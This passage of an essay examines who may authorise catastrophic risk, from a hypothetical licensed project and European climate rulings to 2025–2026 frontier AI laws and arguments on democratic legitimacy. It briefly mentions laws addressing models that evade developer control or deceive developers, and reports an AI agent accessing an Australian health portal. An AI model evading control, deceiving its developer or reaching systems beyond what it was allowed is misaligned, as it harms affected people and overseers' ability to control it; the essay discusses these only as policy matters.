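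The Committee published the result of its third review on 4 December 2026. It saw a risk that Switzerland would miss its 2030 target and asked how the government planned to reach it. According to Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*, the Committee welcomed an outside expert report that Switzerland had commissioned, but asked how the country would strengthen existing tools to monitor its policy. Boursorama's *La Suisse à nouveau épinglée pour inaction climatique* reports that the Committee will return to the case by December 2027. The campaigners, in Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026), read the decision as a clear finding that Switzerland had not complied, but the Committee's requests were milder and mostly for more information.

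The judgment may be part of the difficulty. Bluwstein (2026), in *The Trouble with Carbon Budgets, Offsets and Removals in Climate Litigation*, argues that the Court created an "implementation paradox". It endorsed a national carbon budget and held Switzerland responsible for emissions abroad that Swiss consumption causes, but it avoided the disputed question of how far a country may rely on offsets, which pay for cuts elsewhere, or on removing carbon from the air. In Bluwstein's view, this leaves no meaningful way to carry out the judgment. Leaving the means open makes a court's ruling easier for a democracy to accept, but it also helps a government claim that it has complied.

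The Committee has stronger powers than it has used. It can adopt interim resolutions that criticise a state, and by a two-thirds majority it can ask the Court to rule that the state has failed to obey, though it has rarely taken that second step. In 2022, at the Committee's request, the Court ruled that Turkey had failed to comply with a judgment requiring the release of the philanthropist Osman Kavala, but Turkey kept him in prison. Committee members also represent governments that have their own climate duties, so they may be reluctant to set a standard that campaigners could later use against those governments.

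A judgment can also have effects without being enforced. Columbia Law School's *Defining Success in Climate Litigation* (2025) argues that the real power of such cases often lies in the public debate and political pressure they create. Pavli (2026), in *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny*, notes that three other international courts issued advisory opinions on climate change soon after the Strasbourg ruling. That is some evidence of wider influence, although those proceedings had begun before the ruling.

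Such slow effects would be of little use against the Licence Act. The Court can act faster by ordering interim measures when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, though it mostly uses them to stop deportations. In August 2008, opponents of CERN's Large Hadron Collider asked it for such an order, and it quickly refused. If the judges took the danger of a licensed project more seriously, they could tell the government within days to halt it. But they have no police to enforce the order, and a government that ignored it could start the project long before the Committee of Ministers next met to discuss the case.

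## People without a vote: foreigners and future generations

The Swiss women who won in Strasbourg could at least vote in the referendum that went against them. Of the 8 billion people whom the Licence Act endangers, 7.6 billion live abroad and had no vote, and later generations could not have voted. Philosophers writing about what a democracy's decisions mean for outsiders have looked most closely at war, where a government can order its soldiers to kill people who had no part in electing it.

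### An honest order to fight an unjust war

Suppose a democracy debates in good faith whether a neighbouring country is about to attack, concludes that it is, and orders its army to strike first. The neighbour had no such plan, so the war is unjust, and one soldier suspects this. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, Estlund (2007) argues that under the right conditions the soldier must still obey, and does no wrong by obeying.

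Estlund's argument extends his comparison between a law and a jury's verdict. Jason, a jailer, knows that a fair trial has convicted an innocent man, but Estlund thinks Jason must not let him escape. For readers who doubt this, Estlund changes the case so that the prisoner is guilty of embezzling $1,000 but got 20 years, when anything over five is indefensible. If Jason may never hold someone unjustly, he should release the prisoner after five years, but few people think jailers should revise sentences.

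Estlund thinks Jason would have no such duty if citizens voted people into prison for whatever reasons they liked, because nobody would be trying to find out who was guilty. Likewise, the soldier must obey only if his country pays real attention, in its politics, to whether its wars are just. Estlund would doubt this if officials often lied, or if the people keenest on war had far more power than everyone else. Even then, an order has no authority if it is "not even close" to what would be just on the facts as the government states them, or if the government's view of those facts is wildly unreasonable. He says that an American soldier with good reason to think Iraq harmless still had to fight in the 2003 invasion, provided that American politics met the standard and the government's belief to the contrary was neither absurd nor a pretence.

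The Licence Act contains few orders, but the police officer who has to carry the protester away from the gate is in a position like Jason's. If parliament examined the danger honestly, Estlund's argument suggests that she should remove the protester even if she thinks the protester is right. Her best reason to refuse is the limit on the size of the mistake. Parliament accepts the 1% figure, so she doesn't have to dispute any estimate, only ask whether licensing the project is anywhere near a just response to a 1% chance of killing everyone.

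Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, defends a different account of the soldier's duty. He thinks soldiers have a duty to obey a legitimate state acting in good faith, but their duty not to kill innocent people can outweigh it. They may weigh the two duties only if they have good grounds for thinking the state has made a mistake and are sufficiently confident that it has. Otherwise they must obey. The more likely a mistake is, and the worse the injustice would be, the more carefully they have to check.

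Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, replies that some orders must lack authority because of their consequences. If a soldier's obedience would help cause the collapse of civilisation, and disobeying would cost little, it would be absurd to make him obey until he was especially confident. Renzo answers that a state might also order a war that is necessary to *prevent* such a collapse. If soldiers could ignore any order they had some reason to fear, the state could not count on them when it needed them most. Renzo's answer is good for war, where staying at home can be as disastrous as fighting, but weaker for the officer at the gate, because the project offers large benefits without any protection from extinction.

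Other philosophers doubt that the soldier has any duty to obey. Renzo reports Christiano's view that a state has no authority to fight an unjustified war, and so cannot give its citizens a duty to take part. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (Venezia and Sánchez Brígido, 2023) argues that neither Estlund nor Renzo adequately distinguishes the seriously wrong orders that bind from those that do not. Estlund admits that "not even close" is vague, and "sufficiently confident" is no more precise, so the officer could accept either theory and still not know what to do.

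### What the victims owe

The people the soldier attacks are in a different position from Jason's prisoner, who is subject to the same court as his jailer. Renzo says that if the court's authority explains why Jason must hold the prisoner, it may also explain why the prisoner must accept his imprisonment. But the people in the attacked country were never subject to the state that ordered the war. Even if its authority gives the soldier a duty to fight, it cannot give them a duty to accept the harm caused by its mistake. Renzo thinks the same is true outside war, for instance if a state requires its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that injures people across the border.

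The Licence Act resembles the toxic waste case, since nobody intends to harm foreigners. At best, the argument from parliament's authority gives only the 5% of those exposed who live in the country a reason to put up with the danger.

Defenders of the Act might answer that foreigners have already accepted something similar. States mostly leave one another to decide about their own reactors and chemical works, even near a border, and people in each country benefit from this freedom. That is a good reason not to interfere with a neighbour's ordinary risks. But if every state could license a project like this one, disaster would be more likely than not by the 69th licence, so foreigners have no reason to accept such an arrangement.

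If the Act does not bind foreigners, they have no duty to accept the danger, or to leave the project alone, just because parliament voted for it. But this does not show that the project is wrong. That conclusion depends on the separate claim that the Act does not make the project permissible, so the operator may wrong people by going ahead despite having a licence.

A law can fail to bind foreigners even when the project it licenses is permissible. Suppose again that an asteroid has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and parliament licenses a deflection that carries a 1% risk. A farmer on another continent has no duty to obey that parliament, but the deflection may well be permissible because it makes him safer. Renzo describes a similar case in which a country is fighting an unjust war but its defeat would cause far more innocent deaths than its victory. He thinks its citizens should go on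 fighting to prevent those deaths, not because they were ordered to.

The war case mainly helps to show that parliament cannot waive foreigners' right not to be endangered. Hardly anyone believes that a vote in one country can remove the right of people in another not to be killed. Endangering people is less bad than deliberately killing them, but in both cases the right belongs to the people affected. An opponent of the project must still show that its benefits do not override that right.

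The foreigners' position also helps the protester's case, although she is a citizen and may owe parliament some obedience. Renzo proposes resolving such conflicts by asking who could legitimately complain if the decision went against them. If a soldier fights a war that he is confident is unjust, his victims can complain. If he refuses, his fellow citizens can hardly complain that he should have helped with the killing. This test is harder to apply to the protester, because the project will probably kill nobody and the majority can complain about losing its benefits. But she can be confident that 7.6 billion people face the danger without having had a vote, since the Act's supporters do not dispute it.

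### Who should have had a vote

One way to answer the foreigners' complaint would be to let them vote. Beckman (2023), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, points out that the ideal of equal votes does not determine who should have a vote. When we say men and women should have an equal vote, we do not mean that every man and woman on Earth should vote in Swedish elections. Nearly every state reserves national elections for citizens, but that does not show that citizens are the right group to vote.

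The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the *all-subjected principle* gives a say to everyone whose conduct the decision is meant to regulate.

Beckman, a political scientist at Stockholm University, defends the all-subjected principle, the view that in a democracy the people subject to rules should govern them. Robert Dahl put the principle forward in the 1980s, but Beckman thinks Dahl applied it too narrowly, only to governments, and wavered between defining subjects as people the state compels to obey and as people under its authority. Beckman wants a definition that also works for bodies such as a scout club or the International Chess Federation, which make rules and claim the authority to regulate people's conduct. In his view, that claim is enough to make people subjects, even if the body has no right to their obedience, whereas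 merely being affected by a decision does not entitle someone to vote on it. Beckman says he is trying to make the principle precise, not to prove that it is better than its rivals.

The all-affected principle fits the foreigners' complaint better, because they have as much to lose as any citizen. But it seems to require a world electorate. If all 8 billion people could vote on the Act, its 240 million domestic supporters would need about 3.76 billion more votes, or roughly half of everybody abroad. The principle would also require foreign voters for much smaller decisions. A tax on coffee affects growers on other continents, and a change in interest rates can affect borrowers almost anywhere. We also can't tell whom a vote will affect until we know the options, so somebody has to choose the options before there is an electorate.

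We could avoid most of these difficulties by giving foreigners a vote only when a decision seriously endangers their lives. The coffee tax would then stay a national matter, while the Licence Act would need a worldwide vote. Nobody could organise such a vote today, but that doesn't mean the Act's supporters can do without the world's approval. Even if 51% of the world voted yes, about 3.9 billion people would have refused.

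The all-subjected principle avoids a world electorate, but it has the serious drawback of excluding people whom the project may kill. A fisherman on the other side of the world has no claim to a vote because the Act does not require him to do anything. If a reactor were built on a border, a citizen living 1,000 km away could vote on it, but a family living within sight of it in the neighbouring country could not.

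Beckman can reply that who should vote is a separate question from whose interests the voters should consider. Parliament should take the fisherman's life into account even though he cannot vote for its members. This reasonably defends the principle as an account of democracy, but it also means a decision can be fully democratic without being justified to him. The Act's supporters therefore cannot answer his complaint by pointing out how democratic the vote was.

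Beckman's principle also creates a problem for anyone who thinks that foreigners must leave the project alone, since the 60 to 40 vote gives them no reason to comply whether or not the Act applies to them. If the Act makes it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to obstruct the site, Parliament claims authority over 8 billion people, who would then all seem to be entitled to a vote. If the Act contains no such clause, it gives foreigners nothing to obey.

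### The German climate order

People who do not exist yet cannot vote, but a constitution can still protect them. Article 20a of Germany's constitution, quoted in Albrecht (2024), *The German constitutional climate case*, requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility towards future generations". On 24 March 2021, Germany's highest court applied this article to the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019.

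Germany's Federal Climate Change Act required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and set annual limits until then. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), two of the Act's provisions violated fundamental rights because they lacked adequate rules for updating the targets for 2031 onwards. The court left the provisions in force but gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to add those rules.

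Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and that nobody knows how to remove it on a large scale. Any temperature limit therefore leaves a limited budget of emissions. A country that has a budget of 100 units and uses 9 a year has 10 left after ten years, whereas it would have 40 left if it used 6 a year. A generous allowance before 2030 would force Germans to make drastic cuts afterwards, and since almost everything people do causes emissions, those cuts could restrict almost any freedom. The Court called fundamental rights "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", meaning that parliament may not spare people now by leaving too much of the burden for later.

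This victory for the future was narrower than it may sound. The complainants who won were living people in Germany, some of them children, who could expect to face those restrictions themselves. The Court found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health. It thought Germans might be able to adapt well enough to 2°C of warming, for instance with better flood protection and cooler cities. Nobody can adapt to extinction, so a government that licensed a risk of it could not rely on this argument.

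Twelve people from Bangladesh and three from Nepal had also filed complaints. The Court rejected the argument about freedom in their case because they "live in Bangladesh and Nepal and are thus not subject to such measures". This reasoning closely resembles the all-subjected principle, although it concerns a right instead of a vote. German teenagers could win because German law would later restrict them, whereas a family whose house floods in Bangladesh may suffer from German emissions but does not have to obey German climate law.

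The judges considered separately whether Germany had a duty to protect these complainants from climate change itself, and how such a duty might have to differ for people abroad. They found no breach of any such duty either. They ordered Germany to repay a quarter of the group's expenses, compared with half for the successful complainants. *Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* reports that people in Germany called the decision epoch-making and "post-colonial". That praise seems too generous, because the complainants from abroad lost. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, criticises the Court for making such claims almost impossible for people living abroad.

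The Court held that Germany must work for international climate action and cannot excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. Foreigners will benefit if Germany complies, but the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal did not obtain an order requiring it to do more.

### People who would never be born

The Court also said that the state can have a duty to protect future generations, especially from irreversible harm. But it called this duty purely "objective", meaning that no unborn person has a matching right. Future generations, it said, "do not yet carry any fundamental rights in the present". A girl born in 2040 will have those rights, though, and by then emissions from the 2020s may already have narrowed what she can do with them.

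If the licensed project killed everyone in 2035, that girl would never be born, so she would never acquire a right and no later government would restrict her freedom. The argument that won the case therefore does not apply to her. It concerns how to divide a burden fairly between earlier and later people, and after an extinction there would be no later people to share it.

The objective duty might reach further, since it does not depend on anyone having a right. It would be odd if a constitution forbade a government to leave later generations a ruined climate but let it risk there being none. However, a state does not wrong anyone when its citizens choose to have few children, so the duty can hardly be to maximise births. The Court also describes the aim as sparing future generations "radical abstinence", which assumes that they will exist. A judge could extend the objective duty to extinction,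 but that would go beyond the 2021 order.

Counting lives that never begin as losses greatly raises the stakes. Suppose that 130 million people would be born each year for the next 1,000 years, or 130 billion in all. A 1% chance of extinction would then prevent an expected 1.3 billion lives, about 16 times the 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Philosophers disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss, because nobody exists who is worse off without it. But anyone who thinks it is a loss can explain why extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many smaller disasters.

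Counting future people would also mean counting the project's benefits to them. If those benefits lasted 1,000 years, they might be enormous too. But if researchers could make the project safe within a century, people born after that would get the benefits anyway, so they would lose little if the project waited, but would never live at all if it caused extinction.

Future generations would exist to judge the Act only if the gamble it authorised succeeded. A trustee for them would therefore have to assess the risk as it stood before the gamble, and could not rely on their later gratitude.

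## Frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026: what they permit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The main laws about it, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, mostly require developers to assess dangers and report on them. Unlike the Licence Act, these laws don't name a project and permit it, so to find out whether they authorise a catastrophic risk, we have to look at what they leave developers free to do.

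### Three ways to leave a danger lawful

Lawmakers can leave a dangerous activity lawful in any of these ways:

- *Express licence*: a public body decides that a particular project may go ahead, and the project would be illegal without that decision. The Kalkar reactor needed permits of this kind.
- *Regulated permission*: anyone who meets certain general conditions may go ahead, and no official decides about each project. Most household goods reach the shops this way.
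- *Silence*: no law deals with the danger specifically, so the only limits come from general law, such as the law of negligence.

An official who studies a danger and then grants a permit has accepted that danger on the public's behalf, whereas a legislature that has said nothing may never have considered it. Regulated permission is harder to interpret because lawmakers have considered the activity in general but not the specific project that ends up causing harm.

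### What California requires

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

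- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition gives a number for the harm but none for the probability. A material risk of killing 51 people and a 1% risk of killing all 8 billion both count as "catastrophic", although the second disaster would kill about 157 million times as many. The Kalkar court wanted the permitted probability to fall as the harm grew.

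A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts someone's life in imminent danger, the company must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

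The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to write a framework.

Suppose a company's framework accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for large benefits. The company tests a model honestly, estimates the risk at 1%, publishes a summary and releases the model. SB 53 does not forbid this, though other laws might. The company would break SB 53 if it lied about the 1%, or if its framework set a limit of 0.5% and it released the model anyway.

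### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Law | When the main duties apply | Maximum fine | Who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Filing from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The developer |
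| EU, AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The developer first, but the European Commission can step in |

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law (Davis Polk, *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*). She signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments replaced much of the Act's text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*) and removed the ban on unreasonably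 risky releases.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to requiring a licence, at least in its wording. From 2027, it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. But the statement mostly covers the company's names, addresses and owners, so a company could meet the filing requirement without telling the state anything about how dangerous its model is.

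The more important new requirement in Illinois is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the most significant difference from the other two states. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result. The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. A company could therefore pass with a reckless framework or be marked down for breaking one rule in a very cautious one, which gives companies a small incentive to promise less.

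The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put models on the European market. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They need no approval before release, but the Commission can require a developer to reduce the risk if an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern, and it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

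The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to state in advance which systemic risks they would accept, and to decide on that basis whether to proceed. This is more explicit than anything in the American laws, but the companies still write the criteria for acceptable risk.

All these laws leave out some of the largest dangers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that all three American states exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully used a model in a way that might kill millions, none of the three laws would count this as a catastrophic risk. A state could hardly regulate the army in any case, and the EU's Act has a similar exception for defence and national security. Still, these laws are not evidence that the public accepts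 the military dangers they exclude.

### Washington and the voluntary Accord

Of the three states, only California had a duty to publish a framework in effect in early December 2026. Its law, SB 53, might be temporary, because it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal statute could replace it with something stricter or much weaker. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

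When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, he said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

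He may be right about that, because people ought to keep their promises. But a promise to be careful can only add to a company's duties, and cannot permit the company to endanger people who were not party to the promise. The Accord also does not displace the state laws, because it is not a law.

### Does a published plan mean that the public has accepted the risk?

One could read SB 53 as California's decision to accept whatever danger remains once a company has followed its plan. The Kalkar court read Germany's Atomic Energy Act roughly this way. California's legislature also knew the kinds of danger involved, since its findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and it still chose disclosure over a ban.

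The comparison with reactor licensing fails because nobody has to approve an individual AI model. Germany refuses a reactor a permit when the evidence of safety is weak, but a Californian developer with weak evidence may go ahead if it publishes a plan and follows it. The law firm Akerman makes a similar point about Illinois, whose law does not on its face let the state decide which models are good or bad. Akerman compares the law to the rules on selling shares, which make companies disclose facts and leave buyers to judge the risks.

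Disclosure is a reasonable way to protect investors, because someone who dislikes a company's prospectus can keep her money. But the public can't opt out of an epidemic after reading a company's assessment of the risk, so disclosure helps them only if they can persuade somebody else to act, such as a legislator, a customer or an employee of the company.

The public may not learn much from what companies disclose under these laws. Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the public will get an annual summary that doesn't name companies. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a weapon could help the next person. But the secrecy also makes it hard to say that the public has knowingly accepted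 the danger.

A company can also easily change its framework, whereas a reactor's operator cannot rewrite the conditions of its permit. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The text therefore seems to let a company raise its own limit, release a model that the old limit would have ruled out, and explain the change afterwards.

California's findings suggest that its legislature had not reached a final view. The legislature describes a need to track the technology and alert policymakers to serious risks, and expects that smaller models may require further legislation. It also states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", a sentence that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats. Neither legislature says how much remaining danger is acceptable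 once a company has taken due care.

SB 53 also differs from the Licence Act in leaving existing legal claims intact. Both SB 53 and the Illinois law provide that their duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, so a victim could still sue a developer for negligence. In Hohfeld's terms, these laws give developers new duties but no new privileges. The legislatures decided that, for now, developers should judge how dangerous each model is. They are politically accountable for that decision, but they did not decide that any particular danger is acceptable.

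### Who decided to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI grades the dangerous capabilities of its models under its own Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026, it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the framework's highest level, "Critical", for cyber capabilities. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT users to follow. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

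A Critical grade describes what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is once safeguards are in place. A model with dangerous capabilities may pose little danger if access to it is restricted. The release is therefore no evidence that OpenAI exposed anyone to a risk like the Licence Act's 1%, and the restrictions suggest that OpenAI took the danger seriously.

But OpenAI wrote the scale, rated Astra on it, chose the safeguards and judged them good enough. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. That version counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's threshold. California's law required OpenAI to publish a summary of its assessment, but not to get anyone's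 agreement.

A government inspector might have judged Astra less well than OpenAI's staff, who know the model better. The main argument for an inspector is that she would not profit from the release. SB 53 would give a careless competitor the same freedom to set its own limits, so the public's safety depends partly on which company builds the most capable model.

### A health portal in Australia

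In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it shows that people who use Australian Medicare can be exposed to what an American company's system does, although most of them cannot vote in California or anywhere else in the United States.

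California's SB 53 does little for people abroad affected by an intrusion. It requires companies to tell state officials about incidents that involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases such a risk. An intrusion abroad that hurt nobody might meet none of these conditions, so the company might not have to report it.

Australia's parliament can punish unauthorised access to computers and regulate what foreign companies sell in the country. These powers work reasonably well for a breach that officials can discover and fix. But parliament has no direct control over how a company trains and tests its systems in California, and a penalty afterwards would be useless if the harm were catastrophic.

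The same is true of most people. California, New York, Illinois and the EU together have about 520 million inhabitants, or 6.5% of the world's population. Even if all of them could vote and approved of their laws, more than nine in ten of the people a global catastrophe would kill would have had no say in these laws.

### By what right do the laboratories decide?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the political morality of computing, offers a way to criticise this arrangement even if the companies decide well. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. He argues that anyone who holds it has to answer three questions: what they use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it.

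A good purpose answers only what the power is for. Answering the "how" question requires clear public rules and a way for people to challenge decisions and replace those who make them badly, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy. The "who" question concerns authority, by which he means the right to exercise power, not just the power to create duties. He thinks this right has to come from the people governed, through democratic procedures.

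Lazar compares this authorisation to consent, because both can make an otherwise impermissible act permissible, and infers that it has similar weaknesses. If people do not know what they are authorising, it is doubtful that they have authorised it. They must also be able to tell whether their authorisation still stands, so that they can withdraw it. He therefore adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether someone is using power legitimately and with proper authority. To show why, he imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables by computer and keeps no record. When one orders a passer-by to pick something up, she cannot know that he is a constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

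Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, applies these ideas to AI companies, which he says settle safety questions "unilaterally and intransparently". He accepts that unaccountable power can be justified in a grave emergency when nothing else can deal with the threat, but thinks such cases should be rare. Good internal procedures are not enough to justify a company's power either. Facebook's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Lazar finds many of the board's rulings reasonable and its procedures excellent, but he denies that it has authority to govern, because Facebook set it up by its own decision.

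In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) raise the more basic question of whether people want artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as a system that matches at least the median human at any cognitive task. They complain that public debate is only about guardrails, when people should first decide whether to have AGI, and they say that "a few people at very few companies" are now making that choice. What basis, then, could the laboratories have for thinking they are democratically authorised?

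Having hundreds of millions of users does not give AI companies public consent to impose catastrophic risk, because people who subscribe to a chatbot are buying a service, and people who never use it would be just as exposed to a catastrophe. Some companies have asked the public how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this as democratic input but distinguish it from democratic control, because the company still chooses the questions. They doubt that a public-spirited board can make up for the lack of democratic control, because a board cannot represent everyone affected and investors who have put in billions will eventually set the agenda.

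The laboratories' best answer is that they obey laws made by elected legislatures. SB 53 partly supports this answer, and partly answers Lazar's "how" question, because it requires companies to publish rules and lets the Attorney General enforce them. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that corporate procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot authorise them, and proposes binding public law as part of the remedy. Abiri is writing about legitimacy in Weber's sense, as a matter of public belief, but the point also applies here. Through SB 53, the public requires companies to have a plan but does not decide what the plan contains.

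Applying a theory of government to a company that gives nobody orders may also seem odd. A firm that makes chlorine affects its neighbours' prospects too, and we do not ask who elected its directors. Lazar would reply that all power over others raises his three questions, and that the standards become stricter as the stakes rise. This is plausible for a danger to millions of people, but it doesn't follow that the company itself needs a popular mandate. A public body can inspect the chlorine plant and decide whether the danger to the neighbours is acceptable, but no public body makes that kind of decision about an AI laboratory's models.

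### What the laboratories can say in reply

In a free society, people may do whatever the law does not forbid. Nobody voted on the first printing press or the first smartphone, and if every transformative invention needed majority approval, unpopular research might never begin. Lazar himself says that the "who" and "how" questions are trivial when someone acts within a domain that is properly hers to decide. This is a good answer to the suggestion that AI needs democratic approval merely because it will change society, but it is weaker if AI is dangerous, because a legal privilege to release a model does not remove the moral claims of the people exposed to the danger.

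A better reply is that elected politicians considered tougher laws and chose lighter ones. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch". Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that New York's final law was also narrower and less punitive than the bill legislators first passed. According to the Daily Herald, the Illinois bill's House sponsor said at its signing that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards, rather than banning them or leaving them alone.

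This shows that the light rules were a deliberate choice. A Californian who wants tougher rules lost a fair political contest and has reason to respect the result. But in both California and New York, the legislature first voted for stricter rules and the governor blocked them. Governors are elected too, so this is no objection to the procedure, but it makes the laws weaker evidence of what the public would accept. The comparison with air travel also counts against the sponsor's own law, because aviation authorities certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Australians had no vote in either state, so none of this gives them a reason to accept the danger.

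Tougher rules would also have drawbacks. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a talk from 2026, Lazar asks whether we should build AGI at all, but also warns that efforts to manage its risks encourage governments to centralise authority. We might then avoid the worst dangers by giving up important freedoms. A licensing office that could forbid any model would have great power over a technology that people use to speak, work and learn. This is a strong reason to limit the office to severe dangers and let companies appeal its decisions, but a weaker reason to have no such office, since a handful of executives would then make the same decisions.

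The remaining reply is that nobody knows whether frontier AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. But they think "superintelligence" and AGI get too much attention, while highly capable models that already exist urgently need governing. If they are right, a legislature that built its whole policy around extinction would neglect harms that are already happening.

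Disagreement about the danger is a good reason not to treat anyone's estimate as settled, but it doesn't make the danger negligible. If a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a project carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and a 90% chance that it carries no risk, they should still put the overall risk at 0.1%, which is about 8 million expected deaths. The disagreement supports laws that make companies share what they know, which is what SB 53 does best. But companies can keep releasing models while the reports come in. If those reports showed a serious chance of catastrophe and the legislature still set no limit, it would come much closer to accepting the danger than it did by passing SB 53.

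## Proposals to ban superintelligence or put it to the public

Current laws leave AI companies to decide how much danger is acceptable. Many people want someone else to decide about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some campaigners and politicians would ban it outright, and others would allow it only if the public agreed.

### Asking the passengers

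In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5, with a taxi driver at a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks his passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström grants that a new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, and that nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger. But the driver at least asked the people in the car, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the 8 billion people he might be endangering. No catastrophe followed GPT-5's release, but we would expect that even if the risk was as high as the driver's 1%.

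Häggström accepts Hansson's view that requiring each person's informed consent does not suit projects that affect everyone, but he thinks the companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" and do everyone an injustice by going ahead without it. Part of his reason is that even success would disrupt every kind of work and transform society. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is zero could therefore make the same complaint.

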